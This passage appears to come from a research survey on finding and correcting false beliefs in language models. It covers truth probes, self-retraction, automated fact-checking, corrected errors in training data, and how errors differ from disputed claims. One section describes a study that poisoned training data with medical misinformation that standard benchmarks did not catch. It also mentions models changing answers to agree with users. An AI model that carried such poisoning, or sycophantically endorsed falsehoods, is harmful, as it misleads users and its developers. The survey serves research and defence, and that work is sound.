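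The early work dates from 2022 and 2023. Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without any labels, by searching for one that assigned opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained non-linear classifiers on labelled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark reported linear directions that worked across topics and sentence structures.

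Poulis and colleagues found that such failures depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences like the one about Paris separated true from false almost perfectly. On sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes labeled nearly every true sentence false and nearly every false sentence true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting or multi-step calculation to check.

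### Whether probes work on new material

A probe is useful for finding errors only if it works on statements unlike those it was trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all five kinds and these answers together worked well on all of them, so the model's activations did contain a usable signal.

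Smaller changes can also make a probe fail. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions still worked when the style of language changed, but did poorly on negated statements and broke down when the questions came from a different medical exam. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks found different directions.

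A probe may transfer poorly because it has learned a shortcut. For instance, if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer in its training data, the probe can score well by detecting length. To try to prevent this, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the correct verdict. They balanced the data so that neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could predict this.

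Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which covers more obscure subjects. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe was slightly better on the original trivia (0.77 against 0.76) but much worse on the obscure subjects (0.54 against 0.65). The ordinary probes also read a different token, so the balanced labels may not explain the whole difference. Non-linear probes beat linear ones in five of the six transfer tests.

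### What a truth probe reads

Even if probes transferred better, there would be a more basic problem. A probe can find a false belief only by marking as false something that the model treats as true. If the probe detects what the model treats as true, its labels will match the model's beliefs, including the false ones. For example, if the model has learned that the retention period is one year when it is actually two, the probe will mark "one year" as true and "two years" as false.

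The way researchers train probes does not settle whether a probe has learned to detect what is true or what the model believes. The labels record what is true, but most of the training statements are easy ones that the model gets right, so its beliefs usually match the labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true-or-false labels are a poor stand-in for what a model has learned, because nobody knows exactly what that is. It also points out that a probe with only two classes has to classify contested and underspecified claims as either true or false.

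In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. Some rest on an association with the subject of the question. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the corpus often mentions him together with that city. Others have little to do with the subject, as when a model names a city for someone it has learned nothing about. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted an error as associated if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers.

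For LLaMA-3-8B, probes separated the unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69, and the probability the model assigned to its own answer distinguished them from correct answers no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has stored. Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, so probes are weak on topics people are likely to ask about.

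An associated error is not always a false belief, since the model may also have learned the correct answer, such as that Obama was born in Honolulu. Probes can also partly detect errors that a model repeats. Tan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors when they trained and tested probes on the same question set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they tested on a different set. This may be because some repeated errors are weakly held guesses, which produce different internal states from firmly learned facts. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that most persistent errors changed to "I don't know" at least once when an instruction allowed that answer.

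Nobody has settled what probes measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. If probes do measure belief, even imperfectly, they could be useful once outside evidence has shown that an answer is wrong. They could help establish whether the model believes the answer or merely said it, and so whether to correct a belief or something else.

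### Asking the model to review its answer

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "True" as a score. Tan and colleagues found that this score had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent errors, which the model repeats. It detects self-consistent errors better than semantic entropy does, but in the worst case it is close to guessing.

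Users rarely ask a model to review its answers, so Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back wrong answers unprompted. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might wrongly answer "Hillary Clinton". In a separate conversation, they asked the same model where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, which showed that the model knew enough to reject it. They then put the answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing.

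Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights rarely retracted their wrong answers. On questions of this type, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, and the other two retracted 11% and 13%. On questions that asked for a celebrity's child, the rates were 15%, 3% and 1.5%. The answers the models did retract were usually wrong.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on three other sets of questions and applied them to the model's internal state just after it answered. The probes were poor at predicting whether the answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Models tended to keep answers that the probes scored as true, even answers they contradicted in a separate conversation. This supports the view that a probe measures something like what the model treats as true at that moment.

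Yang and Jia also tested whether this internal state causes the model to retract answers. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations at the end of a new answer. Shifting the activations towards "wrong" made the model retract more than 70% of its answers, including many right ones. Shifting them towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero.

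Training can make models retract more of their wrong answers. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to label its answers as correct or incorrect, it rejected 85% of its wrong answers to questions like the one about politicians, up from 26%, but the proportion of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. This training also required someone to know already which answers were correct. Cheang and colleagues had less success when they trained a model to decline questions it would answer wrongly. It declined 82% of new questions that would have led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that would have led to associated ones.

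The low retraction rates may not apply to current models, because Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often correct themselves. But in their tests, the model already knew the fact it needed to correct its mistake. A model with a settled false belief would repeat it in the separate conversation, and more reasoning from that belief would not necessarily expose it. Slocum and colleagues found that some false beliefs implanted through training survive even when the model scrutinises them.

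A second model can review the answers. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe that read a second model's activations as that model processed the answer, which raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But agreement between models is weak evidence of truth. On three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false. Both models may have learned the same error if many documents repeat it.

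### Which signal suits which error

The table uses the retention period to show what each signal can find. A match means the signal has a reasonable chance of exposing the error.

| Kind of error | Example | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Changing guess | The model says six months, then one year, then five years | Semantic entropy |
| Repeated guess | The model always says one year but would admit that it does not know | An instruction that allows "I don't know"; possibly a probe |
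| Right fact that the model retrieves only sometimes | The model says two years in English and one year in French | Rewording or translating the question |
| False belief that conflicts with other beliefs | The model says one year but tells a haulier to keep 18-month-old timesheets | Consistency checks |
| Statement that the model does not believe | The model agrees to one year because a user insists | Asking again in a separate conversation; a probe trained on similar cases |
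| Steady false belief that fits the model's other answers | The model says one year in every language and approves shredding after 18 months | None |

No signal reliably detects the last kind of false belief, because the model treats it just as it treats a true one. Its answers are stable and agree with each other, a probe is unlikely to flag the belief, and a review starts from the same mistaken fact. A model that had learned only the uncorrected French text could be in this position, and nothing in its answers or activations would show that a corrigendum exists.

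## Checking a suspect belief against outside evidence

Only a source outside the model can expose a steady false belief such as the one-year retention period. In automated fact-checking, a program searches for documents relevant to a claim and has a language model judge what they establish about it. The model that holds the belief can be the judge, provided it decides from the documents and not from memory.

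### How a claim check works

Suppose a model writes that employers must keep working-time records for at least one year, so a haulier may shred its timesheets after 18 months.

1. The program splits the text into single claims. Here there are two, the length of the period and the permission to shred after 18 months.
2. It searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each claim.
3. A judge, usually a language model, reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim, refute it, or contain too little information. Some systems add a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.
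4. The program records the verdict with the passage behind it, including the document's version and date.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, an entry in a fact-checking competition, describes a pipeline with two earlier steps, which pick out the claims worth checking and look for an existing fact-check of each one.

Splitting can go wrong when the facts in a claim depend on each other. Checking "The founder of Acme was born in France" may require one source for who founded Acme, another for the town where she was born, and a third for the country the town is in. In *CECOR*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that treat such a claim as a single unit miss errors that span several linked facts. They have a model turn the claim into a short program, with steps for asking a question, verifying a fact or combining earlier results.

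For the search, many systems combine two rankings of the documents. One ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and the other by similarity of meaning. The checker in Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merges the rankings by giving each passage the score

$$\sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L},$$

where $r_L$ is the passage's position in list $L$, counted from zero. A passage that comes first in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/60 + 1/64, or about 0.032, which beats a passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other (about 0.017). A further model then reorders the results, and the judge reads at most eight passages.

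Recording the source matters because a check can follow every step correctly and still give the wrong verdict. If the search returns the French text of 23 March 2002, the judge will rightly find that it supports "one year". Someone who later learns of the corrigendum can find and reverse that verdict only if the record shows which text the judge read.

### How accurate automated checkers are

Checkers lose accuracy both in finding evidence and in using it. To separate these losses, Pavlíček and colleagues had a model with 9 billion weights check 293 claims. They first made the search easy by using small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had chosen. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 65.0% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims from fact-checking organisations.

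In 34 cases, the checker returned "not enough information" for a claim that the annotators had found to be supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence in 33 of these cases. It abstained in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's validation rules then overturned. One of those 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict was "supported". Because no supporting passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information".

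When the researchers made the checker search some twenty million Wikipedia passages, or all the archived web pages for an AVeriTeC claim, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan several searches did not recover the loss. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence that checkers had found with evidence chosen by annotators, which raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

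Usmanova and colleagues also found that a checker's score on one subject is a poor predictor of its score on another. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a checker's verdicts that are right with the share of cases it catches, averaged over the possible verdicts. The system that did best on biomedical claims scored 0.70 there but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The evidence retrieved for the climate claims was poor, and language models judged those claims less accurately with it than without it.

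DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Without outside sources, standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Live web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's articles were on the web. With summaries of those articles, the best model reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model given the right summary could copy the answer, and the result shows the value of finding an existing fact-check more than an ability to weigh evidence.

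Most of these tests used small models or models from early 2025, so current frontier models would probably do better. But a model may still not use a published correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after it wrote about the claims.

One important mistake a model can make when checking its own beliefs is to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of falsehood. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested whether models could detect made-up legal citations by searching CourtListener, a database of American court decisions. When genuine citations were missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A model that made this mistake about its own beliefs would discard true beliefs about obscure subjects.

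The second is to judge without evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) replaced the relevant passages for 300 claims with unrelated ones. The checkers still gave a definite verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims, possibly from memory. If the model under examination is also the judge, its memory may contain the belief it is supposed to check.

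### Finding errors in what people write

The documents a checker consults are mostly written by people and may be wrong. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper company. Typical errors were "2 tons" for 20,000 tons and "per barrel" for "per gallon". The researchers inserted similar errors into other articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without consulting any source. About 79% of the words it marked were wrong, but it found only 39% of the wrong words. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 52% on the inserted errors and 16.9% on 147 real errors the newspaper had corrected.

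GPT-5.4 was best at detecting errors that the rest of the article contradicted. It did much worse when detecting the error required knowledge of the world, which is where outside evidence would help most.

A model can do better on technical documents, where it can check one part against another. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second GPT-5 pass reviewed each suspected mistake and removed false alarms. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 remaining suspected mistakes (83.2%). In a separate test with 90 mistakes inserted on purpose, the system found 60%. It had no search tool, but in one paper it noticed that a dataset described as having 30 million pairs actually had about 0.3 million. The model must have remembered the right number from training, so a model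 can also use its true beliefs to find errors in a document.

Reference works contain errors too. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. One table dates the title of Duke of Châtellerault 23 years too early, while another article has the right year, 1515. A checker that stops at the first relevant passage could judge the same claim true or false, depending on which passage it found. In FEVEROUS, a widely used test for fact-checkers, 7.3% of the claims labelled supported also had evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia.

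### Officially corrected errors

The misprint in the working-time directive is one of many errors covered by a larger study. In October 2026, Gracia reported how often public training datasets keep errors that institutions have officially corrected, and whether models have learned the corrected versions. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the question, method and expected result of each step before running it.

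The first dataset, EurlexResources, contains European Union law for training legal models. Gracia took corrections that apply to a single language version and searched the dataset's copy of each corrected act for the affected passage. This search was enough to distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset still had the wrong wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%). In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. The number was 20 without scope, the most debatable category.

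Gracia then searched peS2o, a training collection of scientific papers, for papers that journals had retracted. It contained about 12,200, roughly a third of those searched for. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. But a retracted paper is not necessarily wrong. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers, plagiarism for 11%, and duplicate publication for 10%. A checker would therefore need to read the reason for a retraction before counting it against a claim.

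Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers depend on a serious correction and tested five models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on them. The models had no documents to consult. Of the 295 answers, 127 gave either the original or the corrected version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the wrong one. Only one answer stated that the model didn't know.

A rate of 45% is close to what random guessing between the two versions would give, so it does not mean that the models held a false belief in 45% of cases. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 60%. Some answers do look like shared beliefs. For example, all five models answered that a certain test for food-contact plastics is not mandatory, which matches the original regulation but not the corrected text.

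Gracia next showed the same models both versions of each passage and asked which one applies. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When Gracia swapped the order, they chose the same version again in only 44 of 236 cases.

The results changed greatly when Gracia added each passage's date and said which one came from a corrigendum. The four larger models then chose the corrected version 99 to 100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time. This was an easy test because the label practically identified the answer, but it shows that the larger models can apply a correction when the evidence identifies it. The wording of the two passages was not enough, so a checker should retrieve a document's status along with its text. Gracia did not test what such labels would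 do in training documents.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Gracia reports in detail. Six of its quality controls failed. In the control for the legal dataset, a second reading confirmed 24 of 30 cases, fewer than the required 27. Gracia changed the search rule, and the new rule passed with 30 out of 30 on new cases, so the 95.5% depends on the revised rule. The control for retracted papers also failed, with 25 out of 30. Gracia kept that rule, measured its error rate on 150 new cases and adjusted the count. An attempt to measure how often the errors appear on the web failed its control twice, and Gracia replaced it with a minimum count of confirmed copies.

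One AI model, Claude, did all the reading and judging. Most of the controls were further readings by Claude, so if it misunderstood a type of correction, it could have repeated the mistake in the control. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were but instead used two other AI systems, which saw Claude's classifications. The only human reviewer was a law student, who checked a handful of examples and model answers. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

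The uncorrected texts are in the training data and the models sometimes give the uncorrected answers, but the study does not show that the answers came from those texts. Gracia compared a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from, expecting the legal model to prefer the uncorrected wording more often. The legal model preferred it in 53.0% of pairs and the general model did so in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

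### Medical misinformation and a knowledge graph

An experiment that plants the errors can establish that link. In January 2025, a team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published such an experiment in *Nature Medicine*. The team added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public training dataset. Replacing just 0.001% of the data made models trained on it more harmful. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, harmful answers rose by 4.8%.

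The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. A developer who relied on those scores would have missed the poisoning, so someone has to check the individual claims in a model's answers.

The team used a program to compare the medical statements in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program gives the same result each time and does not depend on another language model's memory. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about 81% of its flags were right. However, the graph contains only what someone has entered in it, so the program could mistake a recent discovery for misinformation.

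The figure of 81% also depends on how much of the tested content was harmful. The team was screening the output of models it had poisoned. For a model that rarely gave harmful answers, a larger share of the screen's flags would be false alarms.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a developer extracts 1,000,000 claims that a model believes, of which 2% are false. A checker flags 90% of the false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the true ones (its specificity).

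There are 20,000 false claims, and the checker flags 18,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 true claims, which is 49,000. Of the 67,000 flags in total, only 18,000 (27%) are right. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the claims is false, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)},$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. If the developer removed every flagged belief, the model would lose 49,000 true beliefs along with 18,000 false ones, and 2,000 false beliefs would remain.

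The Wikipedia study shows the same effect on a small scale. Semnani and colleagues ran their system on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44 as contradicting something else in Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of these, or about half.

One remedy is to check only claims that are already suspect. If inconsistent answers or a probe led the developer to a group of claims that were 20% false, 82% of the same checker's flags would be right. But this misses the stable false beliefs that only outside evidence can expose. To find those, the developer has to check claims that look sound.

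### What a second check adds

The developer can also check the 67,000 flagged claims again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first check's, it will flag 90% of the 18,000 false claims again but only 5% of the 49,000 true ones.

| | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
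| Two independent checks | 16,200 | 2,450 | 87% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 16,200 | 24,500 | 40% |

The second check misses another 1,800 false claims, for a total of 3,800. The developer could instead flag every claim that either check rejects, which would miss only 200 false claims but raise false alarms to 95,550. Requiring both checks to agree is usually safer when deciding what to remove from a model.

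As the last row of the table shows, most of the benefit disappears if the checks make the same mistakes, as language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

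Repeating a check with the same model and evidence improves accuracy only slightly. Pavlíček and colleagues found that one judge was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a vote of five readings by the same judge was right on 196. They also had one model propose findings and another audit them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the results more independent of the original judge.

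Different models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same evidence. In *CAAFC* (2026), three models misjudged the same 196 false claims, which the paper attributes to evidence that did not match the claim. A second check is therefore more useful if it draws on a different source that is not a copy of the first. Of the 124 errors in EU law that Gracia confirmed in copies on the web, 113 were on sites other than the EU's own.

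A second website with the uncorrected French text would only repeat the error about the retention period. The English text would reveal a conflict, but a conflict could also mean that the claim is disputed or depends on context, so only the corrigendum can settle which period is correct.

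## Telling errors from disputed claims and claims true only in some contexts

Two documents can conflict without either being wrong. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) retrieved about nine web pages for each of 458 search queries and had expert annotators decide whether the pages conflicted and why. The annotators found a conflict for 297 queries. For 115 of these, the answers differed but could all be right. For another 115, the pages gave opposing opinions or research results, and for 62, some pages were out of date. Only 5 queries had a conflict because a page was simply wrong.

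The researchers picked queries likely to produce conflicts, and search engines rank unreliable pages lower, so the proportions will differ in other collections. But a program that treated every contradiction as an error and deleted whichever claim it rejected would have removed much sound information from this collection.

### Four tests in order

Before anyone treats a suspect belief as an error, it should go through four tests.

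1. Is the claim precise enough to be true or false? If not, define its terms, or leave it alone.
2. Does its truth change with the date, the place, the definition of a word or the work of fiction it comes from? If so, keep the claim and add the missing condition.
3. Do competent sources still disagree after seeing the same evidence? If so, keep the main positions and attribute each to the people who hold it.
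4. Does it rest on a value judgement? If so, attribute it or leave it alone.

Only a claim that passes all four tests is a candidate error. The order of the tests matters because an imprecise claim can look disputed when people just understand it differently, and an undated claim can look disputed when its sources come from different years. Value judgements need their own test because people sometimes agree on them. For example, nearly everyone agrees that torture is wrong, but evidence alone does not establish it.

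### Imprecise claims

The sentence "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" is imprecise. Hase and colleagues point out that it could describe only people with nothing left after essential expenses, or also people with nothing left after a holiday. It is also unclear whether someone with $20 or $1,000 left over counts. Two surveys could use different definitions and report 30% and 60% without either being wrong.

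Removing the sentence as false would be as arbitrary as training a model to assert it. It is best to replace it with a claim that includes a definition, such as the share of people in a particular survey who said they had no money left after paying for housing and food. If nobody can find out which definition the source used, it is better to leave the sentence alone.

Datasets for testing corrections contain many disputed or context-dependent claims. One labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. Another accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although Hase and colleagues found 13 professions listed in a web search. A developer who relied on these labels would change answers that weren't wrong.

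Disagreement between annotators can help find imprecise claims. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two annotators decided which statements on academic subjects were worth checking. They disagreed most often about statements that could be read in more than one way.

### Claims that need a date, a place, a definition or a story

The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required organisations, with some exceptions, to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive on 25 May 2018 and dropped this general duty. A model that tells a company to notify the authority today is wrong, but the claim was right for two decades, and a lawyer dealing with events in 2010 still needs it. The claim should therefore be corrected by adding the dates when it applied. Adding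 dates would not correct the misprint in the working-time directive, because the one-year period was wrong from the day it appeared.

Counts that change over time also need dates. Cattan and colleagues retrieved pages giving the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 35, 37 and 38. A developer can add a date to each such sentence or design the model to account for time. *TiMoE* (2025) takes the second approach by training separate parts of a model on text from separate periods. To answer a question about a particular year, the model can use only the parts trained on text up to that year.

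Other claims are true only in some places. A model asked when the school year starts will often answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether a model handles such questions better if its training documents are labeled with their web address, country and continent. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles, one with the labels and one without. They then asked each model 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, and gave it the name of the country with each question.

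The researchers counted how often changing the country shifted a model's preference towards the right answer for both countries. With 1 billion weights, the model trained on labelled documents did this for 7.8% of the questions, and the model trained without labels did it for 6.0%. With 3 billion weights, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. The labels helped a little and size helped much more, but even the best model failed on about three-quarters of the questions.

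Whether Pluto is a planet depends on the definition of "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the Union calls it a dwarf planet. Some planetary scientists prefer a definition based only on a body's physical properties, and by that definition Pluto is a planet. A model should state the definition along with the answer. If a developer deleted "Pluto is a planet" as false, the model would have trouble explaining why older textbooks list nine planets.

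Everyday questions can also have more than one correct answer, depending on what a word like "biggest" means. The biggest airport in the world by area is King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, but the biggest by number of passengers is Atlanta, according to the pages that Cattan and colleagues retrieved.

For fiction, the missing condition is the name of the work. "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and false as a statement about the residents of Victorian London.

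### Disputed claims and value judgements

Cattan and colleagues include an unresolved medical dispute over whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. One retrieved page cites a few small human studies in which intermittent fasting led to weight loss and reduced the need for insulin. Another advises people with diabetes not to fast, and a third calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. Making the claim more precise resolves part of this conflict, because the pages concern different types of diabetes and partly different outcomes. The remaining disagreement is about how much small studies can show and how to weigh the benefits against the risks. A model should report the main positions, who holds them and on what evidence.

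Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the sausage that became the hot dog, and historians have not settled which is right. A model that believes "the hot dog comes from Frankfurt" goes beyond the evidence, but nobody can show that the belief is false.

A disagreement is a real dispute only if both sides have seen the same evidence. One page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, and another gives 4 April. The second page also says the season ended on 30 May, so the first page's author probably confused the last episode with the premiere. That author would presumably accept the correction after seeing the broadcast dates, which makes the claim an error.

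Some questions mix facts and values. The answer to another of the queries, "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?", depends partly on how many days people take under such a policy, which researchers can measure. It also depends on whether a good policy gives people more freedom or more rest. A developer can split the claim, check the measurable part and attribute the value judgment to those who hold it.

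The belief that the working-time directive requires employers to keep records for at least one year is a candidate error because it passes all four tests. It is precise, and no date, place or definition makes it true. Nobody who has read the corrigendum has grounds to defend it, and it involves no value judgement.

### How well models sort conflicts

Current models can apply such classes only moderately well. Cattan and colleagues gave models the search results for each query, along with definitions and examples of their five classes: no conflict, compatible answers, disputed, outdated and false. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, naming the right class for 65.3% of queries. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 406 of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3%, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%.

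Five queries are too few to test whether a model can recognise a false claim. Khatri and colleagues therefore took 96 queries whose pages agreed and rewrote one page for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered cases as misinformation and wrongly gave the same label to 3.1% of the unaltered ones.

They also tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. When the researchers replaced the single question about the class with a series of yes-or-no questions, much like the four tests above, accuracy fell for all 11. If $d$ is the probability that the pages give different answers and $c$ the probability that those answers are compatible, then

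$$P(\text{compatible answers}) = dc,$$

and the disputed, outdated and false classes share the remaining $d(1-c)$. One model, Jev 1.13, gave an average $c$ of 0.69 for disputed topics, not far below the 0.81 it gave for answers that really were compatible. With $d = 0.9$, that assigns 0.62 to compatible answers and leaves only 0.28 for the other three classes together. The model misclassified 89 of 102 disputed queries as compatible. Asking about disputes earlier in the series did not make any model significantly more accurate than the single question did, and it made four of them significantly worse. The tests therefore seem to work better as definitions that a model reads before it chooses a class than as separate questions whose answers a program multiplies together.

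Removing the publication dates from the pages did not significantly change accuracy. Khatri and colleagues suggest that models recognise outdated pages from their content, such as the words "former" and "as of". A repealed law contains no such words, because its drafters wrote it before it took effect. A checker should look up whether a law is still in force rather than rely on the model to infer this from the text.

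### How models answer when the evidence conflicts

Cattan and colleagues also tested whether models treat each kind of conflict appropriately in their answers. With no guidance, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 36.2% of disputed queries, compared with 74 to 83% of the others. When it failed on a disputed query, it presented only one view or leaned strongly towards one. Its score on disputed queries rose to 73.3% when it first had to predict the kind of conflict, and to 87.9% when the researchers told it the right kind.

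The size of this gain is uncertain because a language model graded the answers. In a similar experiment by Khatri and colleagues, the grader was more lenient, and scores on disputed queries rose from 82.4% without guidance to 97.1% with the right class. Across all queries, predicted classes improved one grader's scores but not another's.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure whether a text ignores conflicts in its sources.

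1. A language model splits the text into single claims.
2. It labels each source document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program calculates the share of claims that have at least one supporting and one contradicting document.
4. For each claim, it also divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim, and it averages the results.

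A claim with three supporting documents and one contradicting document has a ratio of 0.25. A lower ratio is better, because a suitably qualified claim draws less contradiction. For example, "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with documents about people who have severe allergies, while "Most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies" agrees with both those documents and general recommendations.

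The labelling is fairly reliable. On ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly determined whether the documents conflicted 93.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues then asked three models to write short reports on 100 topics, using documents that contradicted each other. About half the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts hardly helped. The share of such claims fell from 51.3 to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9 to 55.8% for Qwen3 32B.

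The measure may be unfair to reports that attribute their claims. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the program may treat these as two one-sided claims, even though the passage as a whole is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed instructions did not do better.

Telling a model about the conflicts can improve its answers. Four models answered two-option TruthfulQA questions using ten web documents per question, then answered again after being shown the conflicts that the method had found. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. On questions with a detected conflict, the models corrected 37 to 74% of their wrong answers and changed 2 to 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

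*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 920 pairs of real web documents that give opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. The pairs cover 81 questions, and experts had determined the right answer to each from scientific evidence. The models could answer only yes or no. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

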